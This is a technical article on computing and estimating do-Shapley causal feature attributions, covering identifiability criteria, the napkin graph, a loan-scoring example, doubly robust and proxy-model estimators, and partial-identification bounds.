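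Symmetry is the axiom most open to dispute. Suppose $X_1$ affects $Y$ only through $X_2$, and $X_1 = 1$ guarantees $X_2 = 1$. Setting either feature to 1, or both, has the same effect on $Y$, so they get equal credit under symmetry. Some people would rather give more credit to $X_1$ because it started the chain. An alternative measure, the *intrinsic causal contribution*, credits each variable only with what it adds to the influences it receives from its own causes. Jung and colleagues show that this measure gives more credit to the earlier feature in a similar example, and so violates symmetry.

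### One effect for every set of features

Each do-Shapley value combines the effects of many interventions, one for each set $T$ of features we might fix. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Jung and colleagues call the do-Shapley values identifiable if $E[Y \mid do(x_T)]$ is identifiable for every $T$.

The ID algorithm can quickly determine whether the effect of any one set of features is identifiable, but running it a billion times is impractical. Parafita and colleagues checked each set when their procedure needed its value. A program that does this may run for hours before it reaches a set whose effect isn't identifiable, wasting the earlier work.

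### No hidden path from a feature to its child

Jung and colleagues prove that all these effects are identifiable if no feature is connected to any of its children by a path of double-headed arrows. This condition applies Tian and Pearl's test for a single intervention to every feature. A program can check it by following the double-headed arrows outward from each feature, in a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the number of features.

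In one example, three features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all affect $Y$. $X_1$ and $X_3$ share a hidden cause, and both affect $X_2$. The graph passes the test because its only double-headed arrow is $X_1 \leftrightarrow X_3$, and neither of these features is a child of the other.

We can compute every value from the equations that Jung and colleagues use for this graph in their simulations. The hidden cause $U$ is 1 with probability 0.4. $X_1$ is 1 with probability 0.8 if $U = 0$ and 0.2 if $U = 1$. $X_3$ is 1 with probability 0.4 if $U = 0$, and always 1 if $U = 1$. $X_2$ is always 1 if $X_1$ and $X_3$ are both 1, and otherwise is 1 with probability 0.3. The outcome is $3X_1 + 0.4X_2 + X_3$ plus noise with mean zero. For an individual with all three features equal to 1, the results are as follows.

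| Features we set | Formula for the expected outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | $\sum_{x_1,x_2,x_3} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | 2.516 |
| $X_1$ | $\sum_{x_2,x_3} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_2 \mid x_1,x_3)\,P(x_3)$ | 3.939 |
| $X_2$ | $\sum_{x_1,x_3} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_1,x_3)$ | 2.720 |
| $X_3$ | $\sum_{x_1,x_2} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_2 \mid x_1,x_3)\,P(x_1)$ | 2.957 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $\sum_{x_3} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_3)$ | 4.040 |
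| $X_1, X_3$ | $\sum_{x_2} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_2 \mid x_1,x_3)$ | 4.400 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | $\sum_{x_1} E[Y \mid x]\,P(x_1)$ | 3.080 |
| all three | $E[Y \mid x]$ | 4.400 |

None of the formulas contains $U$. The do-Shapley values are 1.375 for $X_1$, 0.105 for $X_2$ and 0.404 for $X_3$, which add up to $4.400 - 2.516 = 1.884$.

The hidden cause still affects which formula is correct. When we set $X_1$, the formula uses $P(x_3)$ and not $P(x_3 \mid x_1)$, because $X_1$ has no effect on $X_3$. Among individuals observed with $X_1 = 1$, 49% have $X_3 = 1$, compared with 64% of everyone, and their average outcome is 3.742 instead of 3.939.

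Every Markovian graph passes the test because it has no double-headed arrows. So does any graph in which the features don't affect one another and share no hidden causes with the outcome, even if they share hidden causes among themselves. For graphs of this second kind, the formulas reduce to marginal Shapley values.

### Checking one feature at a time

Jung and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a graph that fails it may still have identifiable do-Shapley values. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) show in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the effects of setting every possible set of features are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature by itself is. With 30 features, checking this takes 30 runs of the ID algorithm instead of about a billion.

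One direction is immediate, since a single feature is one of the sets. The other direction is more surprising, but it follows quickly from the definition of a hedge. Suppose that the effect of setting all the features in $T$ is not identifiable. By Shpitser's corrected criterion, there is a hedge for it, consisting of a set $F$ that contains no member of $T$ and a larger set $F'$ that contains at least one. Choose a member of $T$ that is in $F'$, call it $j$, and consider setting only $j$:

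1. $F$ still contains none of the variables we set, and $F'$ still contains one.
2. The two sets have the same roots as before, and the same double-headed arrows connect their members.
3. The directed paths from the roots to the outcome avoided every member of $T$, so they avoid $j$.

The same pair of sets is therefore a hedge for the effect of setting $j$ alone, so that effect isn't identifiable either. Witter and colleagues reach this conclusion with a longer argument, following the ID algorithm step by step until it fails.

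The argument doesn't work in the other direction. A hedge for one feature can disappear when we also set other features, because $F$ may contain one of them. The effects of intervening on a single feature are therefore the hard ones to identify.

Witter and colleagues assume that every feature is an ancestor of the outcome. This doesn't limit their result, because Parafita and colleagues had already proved that a feature that doesn't affect the outcome has a do-Shapley value of zero, so we can drop it from the graph. They also assume that every combination of values has positive probability. They assume nothing about the form of the equations, so a negative answer means only that the graph and the data are not enough by themselves to determine the attributions.

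The theorem as they word it is about each individual attribution $\phi_i$, and that version is slightly too strong. Consider the wage-subsidy lottery $L$ again, with $L \to I \to S$ and $I \leftrightarrow S$, and suppose we want to divide the credit for someone's savings between the lottery and income. The effect of income isn't identifiable. But once we set income, the lottery has no further effect, so $v(\{L, I\}) = v(\{I\})$ and the lottery's attribution simplifies:

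$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{L\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{L,I\}) - v(\{I\})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[E[S \mid L] - E[S]\bigr].$$

We can compute this from data, even though income's attribution remains unknown. A failed check therefore means that we can't compute the attributions of all the features, but we can sometimes still compute a few.

### The napkin graph

The two criteria give different results for the graph with the chain $W \to Z \to X \to Y$ and the double-headed arrows $W \leftrightarrow X$ and $W \leftrightarrow Y$. This is the earlier example for the ID algorithm, with $C$ renamed $W$. It is called the *napkin graph* because Pearl reportedly sketched it on a napkin, according to *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026).

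Jung and colleagues' condition fails here because the path $X \leftrightarrow W \leftrightarrow Y$ connects $X$ to its child. But the effect of each of the three features on $Y$ is identifiable:

- For $Z$, we adjust for $W$, which blocks every back-door path.
- For $W$, we use the front-door formula, with $Z$ as the intermediate variable.
- For $X$, neither method works, but the ID algorithm found a formula.

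Do-calculus shows where that formula comes from. Since $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, setting $Z$ as well as $X$ changes nothing. Once somebody has set $Z$, the only connection between $X$ and $Y$ apart from the effect of $X$ itself is $X \leftrightarrow W \leftrightarrow Y$. Two arrowheads meet at $W$, so we can observe $X$ instead of setting it. Adjusting for $W$ then gives

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x, do(z)) = \frac{P(x, y \mid do(z))}{P(x \mid do(z))} = \frac{\sum_w P(x, y \mid z, w)\,P(w)}{\sum_w P(x \mid z, w)\,P(w)}.$$

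Suppose the hidden causes are two fair coins, where $U_1$ affects $W$ and $X$, and $U_2$ affects $W$ and $Y$. $W$ is 1 only if both coins are 1. When $Z = 1$, the chance that $X = 1$ is 0.8 if $U_1 = 1$ and 0.2 otherwise. When $X = 1$, the chance that $Y = 1$ is 0.9 if $U_2 = 1$ and 0.3 otherwise. Setting $X$ to 1 would therefore make $Y = 1$ in 60% of cases. An observer who never sees the coins would find the following when $Z = 1$.

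| $W$ | $P(w)$ | $P(X{=}1 \mid Z{=}1, w)$ | $P(X{=}1, Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1, w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The numerator is $0.25 \times 0.72 + 0.75 \times 0.16 = 0.30$ and the denominator is $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.50$, so the formula gives the correct 0.60. Adjusting for $W$ in the usual way among cases with $Z = 1$ would give $0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.525$.

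*Causal Inference with the Napkin Graph* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests like Jung and colleagues' fail on this graph. When we set $X$, the distribution of $Y$ is identifiable, but the joint distribution of $Y$, $Z$ and $W$ is not. Jung and colleagues' condition guarantees that we can compute the joint distribution of all the variables after an intervention, but an attribution requires only the average of $Y$. Guo and colleagues also point out that $Z$ meets the usual conditions for an instrument once we account for $W$. Identifying the effect of $X$ on $Y$ in the napkin graph requires none of the extra assumptions that instruments normally do, because $X$ and $Y$ have no hidden common cause of their own.

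Witter and colleagues' criterion therefore gives the right answer for this graph. Some sets of features also share a value. $X$ lies on every directed path from $W$ and $Z$ to $Y$, so any set that contains $X$ has the value $E[Y \mid do(x)]$. Setting $W$ and $Z$ together has the same effect as setting $Z$ alone. The eight sets therefore have only four distinct values, one for setting nothing and one for setting each feature alone.

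### The loan graph

The loan graph fails both criteria. Jung and colleagues' condition doesn't hold because income and savings share a hidden cause and savings is a child of income. The effect of savings alone on the score is identifiable, because the lender can adjust for income, but the effect of income alone isn't.

For A, the lender knows three of the four values it needs: $v(\varnothing) = 0.5$, $v(\{S\}) = 0.8$ and $v(\{I,S\}) = 0.9$. Putting them into the two-feature formula gives

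$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{I\}) - 0.2, \qquad \phi_S = 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{I\}).$$

Without $v(\{I\})$, the lender cannot determine the attribution for either income or savings, even though it can compute the effect of savings alone. The Shapley value for savings includes what savings add once income is fixed, which depends on $v(\{I\})$. Raising $v(\{I\})$ by 0.10 lowers the attribution for savings by 0.05 and raises the one for income by 0.05, so their sum stays at 0.40.

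The same thing happens with more features, though the error is spread less evenly. In the Shapley formula, $v(\{j\})$ has weight $1/n$ in feature $j$'s attribution and $-1/(n(n-1))$ in each of the others. With 10 features, an error of 0.10 in $v(\{j\})$ alone would change $\phi_j$ by 0.01 and every other attribution by about 0.001 in the opposite direction. Other sets that contain $j$ may have unidentifiable values too, and their errors would add to this one or cancel it.

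Recording another variable can solve the problem. If income affects savings only through the employer savings scheme, and the lender records membership, then savings are no longer a child of income and the graph meets both criteria. The front-door formula then gives A attributions of 0.145 for income and 0.255 for savings, the same as those obtained using the figures for family wealth.

The lender could also include membership as a feature to be explained. If A belongs to the scheme, the do-Shapley values are 0.13 for income, 0.06 for membership and 0.21 for savings. But a variable can help identify the attributions without receiving one itself. Jung and colleagues suggest projecting a graph onto the features of interest. If the lender projects out membership, $I \to S$ again appears next to $I \leftrightarrow S$, and the smaller graph fails both criteria. The lender should therefore derive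 its formulas from the full graph before choosing which features to report.

### What knowing the model adds

Both criteria use only the graph, so they treat the equation for the prediction as unknown even though the lender has it. This makes them stricter than necessary in some cases.

Knowing the model always determines the total attribution to divide among the features, because the expected prediction with every feature fixed is $f(x)$, which the lender can get from a single query. If $Y$ is actual repayment instead, and family wealth affects both savings and repayment, then even the effect of setting all the features may not be identifiable, which would leave the total unknown.

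A lender who knows the model may also be able to remove arrows from the graph. If the formula ignored savings, the lender could delete $S \to \hat{Y}$. Savings would then no longer be an ancestor of the prediction, and income's effect on the score would follow from the formula alone.

A less obvious gain comes from the way the model combines its inputs. In the hedge without a bow described earlier, $X$ affects $Z_1$ but not $Z_2$, and data determine how each of them behaves when somebody sets $X$, but not how often they agree. Both criteria therefore reject the graph, and rightly so if the model's output might depend on whether the two features agree. But if we know that the model is $f = a + b Z_1 + c Z_2$, agreement is irrelevant, and

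$$E[f \mid do(x)] = a + b\,E[Z_1 \mid x] + c\,E[Z_2].$$

Every term on the right can be computed from data. Witter and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that an average may be identifiable under extra assumptions even if the full distribution is not.

Chen and Darwiche (2024) show in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* that knowing a variable is an exact function of its parents can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, even when the function itself is unknown. They remove such variables from the graph in a way that preserves identifiability. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) describes this removal as a preprocessing step, after which the standard tests apply. Lenders often use features like this, such as a debt-to-income ratio, which is calculated from two other entries on the form.

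None of this determines A's attributions, since the earnings model and the wealth model share the lender's formula. But the formula leaves the lender with only one unknown, $p = P(S{=}1 \mid do(I{=}1))$, the probability that someone would have high savings if somebody gave them a high income. The attribution to income is $0.3p - 0.05$, and the attribution to savings is $0.45 - 0.3p$.

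## How are these attributions estimated, and how accurate are the estimates?

If an attribution is identifiable, a lender with unlimited records could compute it exactly. With only a few thousand records, it has to estimate each value $v(T)$ and then combine the estimates into Shapley values. The lender can either find the formula for each value, called an *estimand*, and estimate its parts from the records, or train a single causal model on the records and intervene on that model.

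### Weighting, regression, or both

Jung and colleagues built three estimators of the first kind. The loan example shows how they work if we suppose the lender does have family wealth on file. The lender wants to estimate $v(\{I\})$, the average score if everyone had a high income, which is 0.69. Among applicants who actually have high incomes, those from wealthy families score 0.84 on average and the others 0.54.

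*Inverse probability weighting* uses only the high-income applicants, and gives more weight to those whose background made a high income unlikely. The chance of a high income is 0.8 in wealthy families and 0.2 in the others, so the weights are $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and $1/0.2 = 5$. These two groups make up 40% and 10% of all applicants, which gives

$$0.4 \times 1.25 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.54 = 0.69.$$

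*Outcome regression* predicts what each applicant would score with a high income, given their family wealth, and averages the predictions over all applicants. Half the applicants come from wealthy families, so the average is $0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.54 = 0.69$.

Each method relies on one fitted model, which may be wrong. If the regression leaves out family wealth, it predicts 0.78 for everyone. If the weighting model gives everyone a 50% chance of a high income, all the weights are 2 and the estimate is again 0.78.

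The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the regression's predictions and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors. With the bad regression and the right weights, the correction is

$$0.4 \times 1.25 \times (0.84 - 0.78) + 0.1 \times 5 \times (0.54 - 0.78) = -0.09,$$

which brings 0.78 back to 0.69. With the right regression, the errors average zero within each group, so bad weights do no harm. But if both parts are wrong in the ways just described, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.78.

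When both parts are only slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors. Suppose each part's error shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of records. With 10,000 records, each error is 0.1, but their product is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. This makes it safer to use flexible machine-learning methods, whose errors often shrink slowly as records are added. Jung and colleagues also split the records in half, fit the parts on one half and evaluate the formula on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

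To avoid estimating a value for every set of features, the method draws random orders of the features and averages the change in value as each feature is added. The error from this sampling is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

The general estimators for these attributions cover only two classes of graph: those with no hidden common causes, and those in which the features don't affect one another and share no hidden causes with the outcome. The graph with the employer savings scheme belongs to neither class. Its attributions are identifiable, but the lender would have to work out an estimator for the front-door formula separately.

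### How well the formula-based estimators did

Jung and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data from three graphs, each with three features and the outcome $3X_1 + 0.4X_2 + X_3$ plus noise. One was the graph from the previous section in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ share a hidden cause and both affect $X_2$. This graph lies outside the two classes, but its formulas happen to suit the estimators. The simulations used 50 sample sets of 100 to 1,000 records.

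All three estimators performed about equally well without added errors. When Jung and colleagues added artificial errors that shrank at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ to the fitted parts, the doubly robust estimator converged fastest and varied least. It also converged when they deliberately misspecified either the regression or the weights.

They also compared the feature rankings from the doubly robust estimates and from conditional Shapley values with the ranking from the true do-Shapley values. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

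| Graph | Doubly robust | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause of $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| Features don't affect one another | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Conditional values can rank features in the wrong order, as they do for the individual with all three features equal to 1. In the graph with the hidden cause, this individual's conditional values are 1.143 for $X_1$, 0.525 for $X_2$ and 0.216 for $X_3$, while the true do-Shapley values are 1.375, 0.105 and 0.404. The conditional value for $X_2$ is five times its true value and higher than the one for $X_3$, largely because $X_2 = 1$ is evidence that $X_1 = 1$, and $X_1$ has by far the largest effect on the outcome.

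The correlations are a coarse measure of accuracy. With three features and no ties, the correlation for a single ranking can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a value like 0.8 must be an average over several rankings. The average would be 0.8 if two neighbouring features were in the wrong order for two in five individuals. Even when the ranking is perfect, the attributions can be the wrong size.

A second set of simulations imitated the subscription business, with nine features and up to 10,000 records. The doubly robust estimator again had the smallest errors. The average estimated importance was 0.13 for bug reports and 0.12 for product need, which is hard to explain because their coefficients in the equation for renewal are 0.015 and 0.9. Jung and colleagues also ran a version with some features hidden, but they removed product need from its equation for renewal. They therefore didn't test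 the estimators on a hidden cause like the one that made the discounts misleading in SHAP's own example.

### Training one model for every intervention

With 30 features, the formula-based approach could require a billion formulas, each with its own parts to fit. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training a *proxy causal model*, a set of made-up equations that follow the assumed graph and reproduce the observed data:

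1. Draw the graph, with a hidden variable for each double-headed arrow.
2. For each measured variable, set up a flexible function, such as a neural network, of its direct causes, its hidden causes and its own noise. Give the hidden variables any convenient distribution, such as a bell curve.
3. Adjust the functions until the model's distribution matches the records.
4. To estimate $v(T)$, draw the hidden variables and noise at random, run the equations from causes to effects while holding the features in $T$ at the applicant's values, and average the resulting scores.

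The proxy can give correct effects even though nobody knows the real hidden causes or their distribution. If training succeeds, the proxy has the same graph and observed distribution as the real system, which together determine the value of any identifiable effect, even if the proxy's equations are very different from the real ones. Parafita and colleagues refer readers to a formal proof by Kevin Xia and colleagues (2021), who studied *neural causal models*. The argument assumes unlimited data and functions flexible enough to match the distribution exactly.

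If the effect isn't identifiable, the same program still returns a number. Suppose the lender trains a proxy on the original loan graph, with both $I \to S$ and $I \leftrightarrow S$. Training could produce the earnings model, the wealth model or one of many others that fit the records equally well. Income's attribution could then be 0.19 or 0.10, depending on details like the random numbers used to start training, and the output wouldn't show that the effect isn't identifiable.

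Training several proxies and comparing their estimates might reveal the problem, but agreement between them wouldn't rule it out, since the same training method could favour the same solution every time. Checking identifiability first is safer and takes only one run of the ID algorithm per feature.

### Tests of the proxy models

Parafita and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated graph in which five features form a chain, $Z \to X \to A \to B \to C$, and a hidden cause affects $X$ and $B$. The prediction model takes $Z$, $X$ and $C$ as inputs, and its attributions are identifiable. The graph is like the savings scheme, with $X$ as income, $A$ as membership and $B$ as savings.

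In each of 30 repetitions, Parafita and colleagues trained several proxies on simulated data and compared the proxies' do-Shapley values for 1,000 individuals with those they got by intervening on the simulation itself. A proxy with only linear equations reproduced the data poorly and had larger errors. Proxies built from *normalizing flows*, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a more complicated one, gave the best results. The feature importances were much the same as when the proxies' data included the common cause. In a worked example for this graph, the proxy's hidden cause has a bell-curve distribution, though the simulation draws the real one from a lopsided chi-squared distribution.

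Marginal Shapley values gave too much credit to $Z$ and $C$ and too little to $A$ and $B$, which affect the prediction only through $C$. The proxies were clearly more accurate, but Parafita and colleagues show their errors only as box plots, so it is hard to tell how large the errors were relative to the attributions. They also left out formula-based estimators, saying that these need manual work for each set of features, so the experiment doesn't show whether proxies or formula-based estimators are more accurate.

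The method was also tried on two real data sets, where nobody knows the true attributions. For diabetes, the most important features were high blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index. For hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., the most important was the hour of the day.

The rental study explains actual rentals instead of a model's prediction. The features' attributions add up to $E[Y \mid do(x)] - E[Y]$, but the number of rentals in a particular hour usually differs from $E[Y \mid do(x)]$. Parafita and colleagues prove that this difference is the do-Shapley value of the outcome's noise term, provided that the noise is added to the outcome and no hidden cause connects the outcome to any other variable. In the rental data, noise was the second most important factor, after the hour. The researchers drew both graphs using common sense and ask readers to treat the results as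 illustrations.

### Sets of features with the same value

A trained proxy doesn't remove the other difficulty, which is the number of sets. Often, though, many sets must have the same value, as in the napkin graph. In the chain $A \to B \to Y$, $v(\{A,B\}) = v(\{B\})$ because $A$ affects $Y$ only through $B$. The Shapley values then need only three of the four values:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr], \qquad \phi_B = v(\{B\}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{A\}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\varnothing).$$

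A feature in a set is redundant if every directed path from it to the outcome passes through another member of the set. This follows from Rule 3 of do-calculus, so it holds even when there are hidden common causes. Parafita and colleagues wrote an algorithm that removes redundant features from a set and stores the value of the remaining set, so that a program needn't compute it again.

In random graphs with up to 20 features, the share of sets the algorithm still had to evaluate approached the share of possible arrows that were present. When one in ten possible arrows was present, the algorithm avoided about 90% of the evaluations. In a timing test on random graphs with one in four possible arrows present, the whole calculation ran about ten times faster than when every set was evaluated as it came up, and twice as fast as when values were stored but redundant features weren't removed.

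Parafita and colleagues also ran the method once on a graph with 100 features. Because 100 features have about $10^{30}$ subsets, they sampled 1,000 orderings of the features to explain the prediction for one individual. Training the proxy took 16 seconds. The explanation took 21 minutes with the algorithm and 26 without it, a smaller saving than in the other tests. The average error was 0.00027. The run shows that the computation is feasible, but the conditions were close to ideal because the simulated equations and the proxy were both linear and there were no hidden common causes.

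Unfortunately, there is no computation to save when every feature is a direct input to the model, as in the loan example. Income affects the score directly as well as through savings, so setting the value of savings never makes income redundant. Parafita and colleagues reply that developers should often leave some features out of their models anyway. That doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, though it may be good advice for building one.

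### Exact computation

Witter and colleagues use the same redundancy to compute do-Shapley values exactly. They put sets that must have the same value into a group. Each group has a smallest set, without redundant features, and a largest set, which includes every feature that the smallest one makes redundant. In the chain, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are the smallest and largest sets of one group. If $v(c)$ is the value of group $c$, then

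$$\phi_j = \sum_c w_j(c)\,v(c),$$

where the weight $w_j(c)$ depends only on the sizes of the smallest and largest sets and on whether $j$ belongs to them. For the group with $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$, the weight is 0 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, in agreement with the equations above.

The algorithm finds the groups by starting with the set of all features. It removes one feature at a time from a group's largest set, choosing only features that are also in the group's smallest set. Each removal gives the largest set of another group. In the chain, $\{A,B\}$ leads to $\{A\}$ and then to the empty set. The running time is proportional to the number of groups. A chain of 20 features has about a million sets but only 21 groups. If all 20 features affect the outcome directly, however, every set is its own group.

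If there are too many groups, the program can evaluate a limited number and estimate the rest. Witter and colleagues combined this with two existing estimators, RegressionMSR and LeverageSHAP, which normally sample sets without using the graph. In 156 real tabular datasets, there were often far fewer groups than sets. The next table gives the median relative squared error for different budgets.

| Budget as a share of the number of groups | RegressionMSR | RegressionMSR with groups | LeverageSHAP | LeverageSHAP with groups |
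|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0079 | 0.00038 | 0.0082 | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 0.00088 | 0.000011 | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |
| 75% | 0.00014 | 0.0000006 | 0.00048 | 0.00099 |

Using groups consistently improved RegressionMSR but made LeverageSHAP's median error worse at all three budgets, although Witter and colleagues write that the versions with groups consistently did better. Once the budget covered every group, the median error of both fell to practically zero. The versions with groups also took longer to run because they have to explore the graph.

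These results are about computation only. Witter and colleagues learned a graph from each data set, fitted equations to it and treated the fitted model as the truth. The learning method produced graphs without double-headed arrows, so none of the 156 tests involved a hidden common cause. The graphs are also not necessarily plausible. For example, the graph for a data set of Brazilian homes includes rent and fire insurance among the causes of a home's floor area.

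### When the graph is wrong

Suppose the lender leaves out the double-headed arrow between income and savings. Weighting, regression, their doubly robust combination and a well-trained proxy would then all give A's income an attribution of 0.19, instead of the 0.145 that follows from the figures for family wealth.

Double robustness doesn't protect against a wrong graph, because it only guards against a bad regression or bad weights when the formula itself is correct. A good fit to the data doesn't show that the graph is right either. In the loan example, a proxy without the double-headed arrow can fit the records perfectly. Parafita and colleagues found that proxies with a better fit gave more accurate attributions, but all of those proxies had the correct graph.

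Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the graph, and Witter and colleagues leave measuring the effect of such mistakes to future work. Unlike doubly robust estimators, proxy models have no second model to correct a badly wrong equation, so the error can carry over to every variable further along the graph. Parafita and colleagues call the lack of doubly robust guarantees a definite disadvantage, but they still prefer proxies for complicated graphs, where deriving a separate estimator for each set of features would be impractical.

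## What can be said about a prediction when the effect is not identifiable?

By drawing the double-headed arrow between income and savings, the lender avoids a wrong answer but can't calculate a single number for the effect of A's income. It can still calculate a range, because its records rule out some values of the one unknown, $p = P(S{=}1 \mid do(I{=}1))$, the chance of high savings if somebody gave everyone a high income.

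### The worst cases

Half of all applicants already have high incomes. Giving them one changes nothing, so those who also have high savings, 0.4 of all applicants, would still have them. The other half have low incomes, and no record shows what they would save if they earned more. At one extreme none of them would have high savings, and at the other all of them would:

$$P(I{=}1, S{=}1) \;\le\; P(S{=}1 \mid do(I{=}1)) \;\le\; P(I{=}1, S{=}1) + P(I{=}0).$$

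So $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9. James Robins published bounds of this kind in 1989, and the economist Charles Manski in 1990. They are usually called *no-assumption bounds*, although they do assume that people with high incomes would have saved the same amount if somebody had given them those incomes. The records alone can't narrow the range, because every value in it occurs in some model that has the loan graph and reproduces the lender's table.

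A's attributions are $0.3p - 0.05$ for income and $0.45 - 0.3p$ for savings, so each value of $p$ gives one pair.

| $p$ | Income's share | Savings' share | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.33 | no low earner would have high savings on a high income |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | the wealth model |
| 0.65 | 0.145 | 0.255 | the earlier figures for family wealth |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.21 | the earnings model |
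| 0.833 | 0.20 | 0.20 | a tie |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.18 | every low earner would have high savings on a high income |

The lender therefore can't tell A which feature mattered more. It can say that both of them raised the score. That wasn't obvious in advance, because for all the lender knows, a high income could make high savings up to 20 percentage points *less* likely, or up to 80 points more likely. Income's share stays positive because 0.10 of it comes directly from the formula, while the indirect part is between −0.03 and 0.12. (B's attributions have the same ranges with the signs reversed.)

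Reporting the two ranges separately would be misleading. Every row of the table adds up to 0.40, but ranges of 0.07 to 0.22 for income and 0.18 to 0.33 for savings seem to allow any total from 0.25 to 0.55.

The lender can give the sign of income's effect on the score only because it knows part of the mechanism, its own formula. Most analysts have no such knowledge. *Introduction to Partial Identification*, a tutorial, simulates 1,000 workers, some of whom receive job training. Previous experience, which the analyst doesn't see, affects both who gets trained and who finds a job. Trained workers are 38 percentage points more likely to find a job, and the true effect of training is 27 points, but the no-assumption bounds run from −30 to 70. When the cause and the outcome each have two values, these bounds are always exactly 100 points wide, so they can never rule out an effect of zero. Increasing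 the sample from 100 workers to 5,000 did not narrow them.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

If a higher income never lowers anyone's savings, the 10% of applicants who have high savings on a low income would also have high savings on a high income. This assumption raises the lower end of the range for $p$ from 0.4 to 0.5. Economists call it *monotone treatment response*. Yasenov used it to study immigration and the labour market, and credits Manski and Pepper (2000) with working out the implications of this and two related restrictions.

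Suppose instead that the hidden causes push income and savings in the same direction, as family wealth presumably does. Under this assumption, called *monotone treatment selection*, today's low earners would be no more likely to have high savings at the same income than today's high earners, 80% of whom have them. That lowers the upper end to $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The lecture notes *Manski Bounds* show that, under the same assumption, the average effect can't be larger than the raw difference between the two groups.

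The second assumption is enough to put savings first, because it rules out the tie at 0.833 and savings lead throughout the remaining range. With both assumptions, income's share is between 0.10 and 0.19 and savings' share is between 0.21 and 0.30.

Neither assumption is certain. A pay rise might make someone lose a benefit that had let them save, or lead them to take on a large mortgage. If children of wealthy parents often choose badly paid work, family wealth lowers income while raising savings, and the second assumption may fail. The records allow one weak check. Together, the two assumptions imply that high earners have high savings at least as often as low earners do. In the records, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have high savings, but many models that violate one or both assumptions would produce the same pattern.

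### Response types

These bounds were easy to find by hand. A general method for harder cases starts by replacing the hidden causes with a list of the ways a person could respond. If income and savings each have two values, the list has only four entries.

| Response type | Savings on a low income | Savings on a high income |
|---|---|---|
| never | low | low |
| follow | low | high |
| reverse | high | low |
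| always | high | high |

Whatever the hidden causes are, and however many there are, all that matters about a person here is their current income and their response type. That makes eight kinds of people. Write $q_{0,\text{follow}}$ for the share of applicants who have low incomes and the "follow" type, and so on. The lender's table then gives four equations:

$$q_{1,\text{follow}} + q_{1,\text{always}} = 0.4, \qquad q_{1,\text{never}} + q_{1,\text{reverse}} = 0.1,$$

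$$q_{0,\text{reverse}} + q_{0,\text{always}} = 0.1, \qquad q_{0,\text{never}} + q_{0,\text{follow}} = 0.4.$$

The quantity of interest is $p = 0.4 + q_{0,\text{follow}} + q_{0,\text{always}}$. Finding its smallest and largest values that satisfy these equations with no negative shares is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. The answers are again 0.4 and 0.9.

Assumptions are added to the program as constraints. Monotone response sets both "reverse" shares to zero, and monotone selection requires $q_{0,\text{follow}} + q_{0,\text{always}} \le 0.4$. An analyst can also relax an assumption slightly rather than drop it. If up to 5% of applicants may be of the "reverse" type, the lower bound falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Lafférs (2015), in *Bounding Average Treatment Effects using Linear Programming*, relaxed assumptions in this way to study the effect of parents' schooling on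 their children's, and found that even mild departures from the usual assumptions may widen the bounds substantially.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl developed the approach in the 1990s for trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment. Each patient responds to the assignment in one of four ways and to the treatment in one of four ways, so the hidden variable needs only 16 values.

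### Graphs with several hidden causes

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended this to every semi-Markovian graph whose measured variables have finitely many values. They proved that we can replace each hidden variable with one that has finitely many values without changing the possible answers to any interventional or counterfactual question. To find how many values are enough, we count the possible response functions for each member of the hidden variable's confounded component and multiply the counts. For income and savings, this gives $2 \times 4 = 8$.

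An earlier version of the work, *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Distributions* (2021), shows why the problem is no longer linear. Take the chain $Z \to X \to Y$ with two separate hidden causes, one of $Z$ and $X$ and one of $X$ and $Y$. All three variables are in one component, so each hidden cause needs $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ values. The hidden causes are independent, so the probability of any combination of their values is a product of two unknowns, and the equations become polynomials. We could keep the program linear by merging the two causes into one, but $Z$ could then be correlated with how $Y$ responds to $X$. The original graph rules out this correlation, so the bounds might be wider than necessary.

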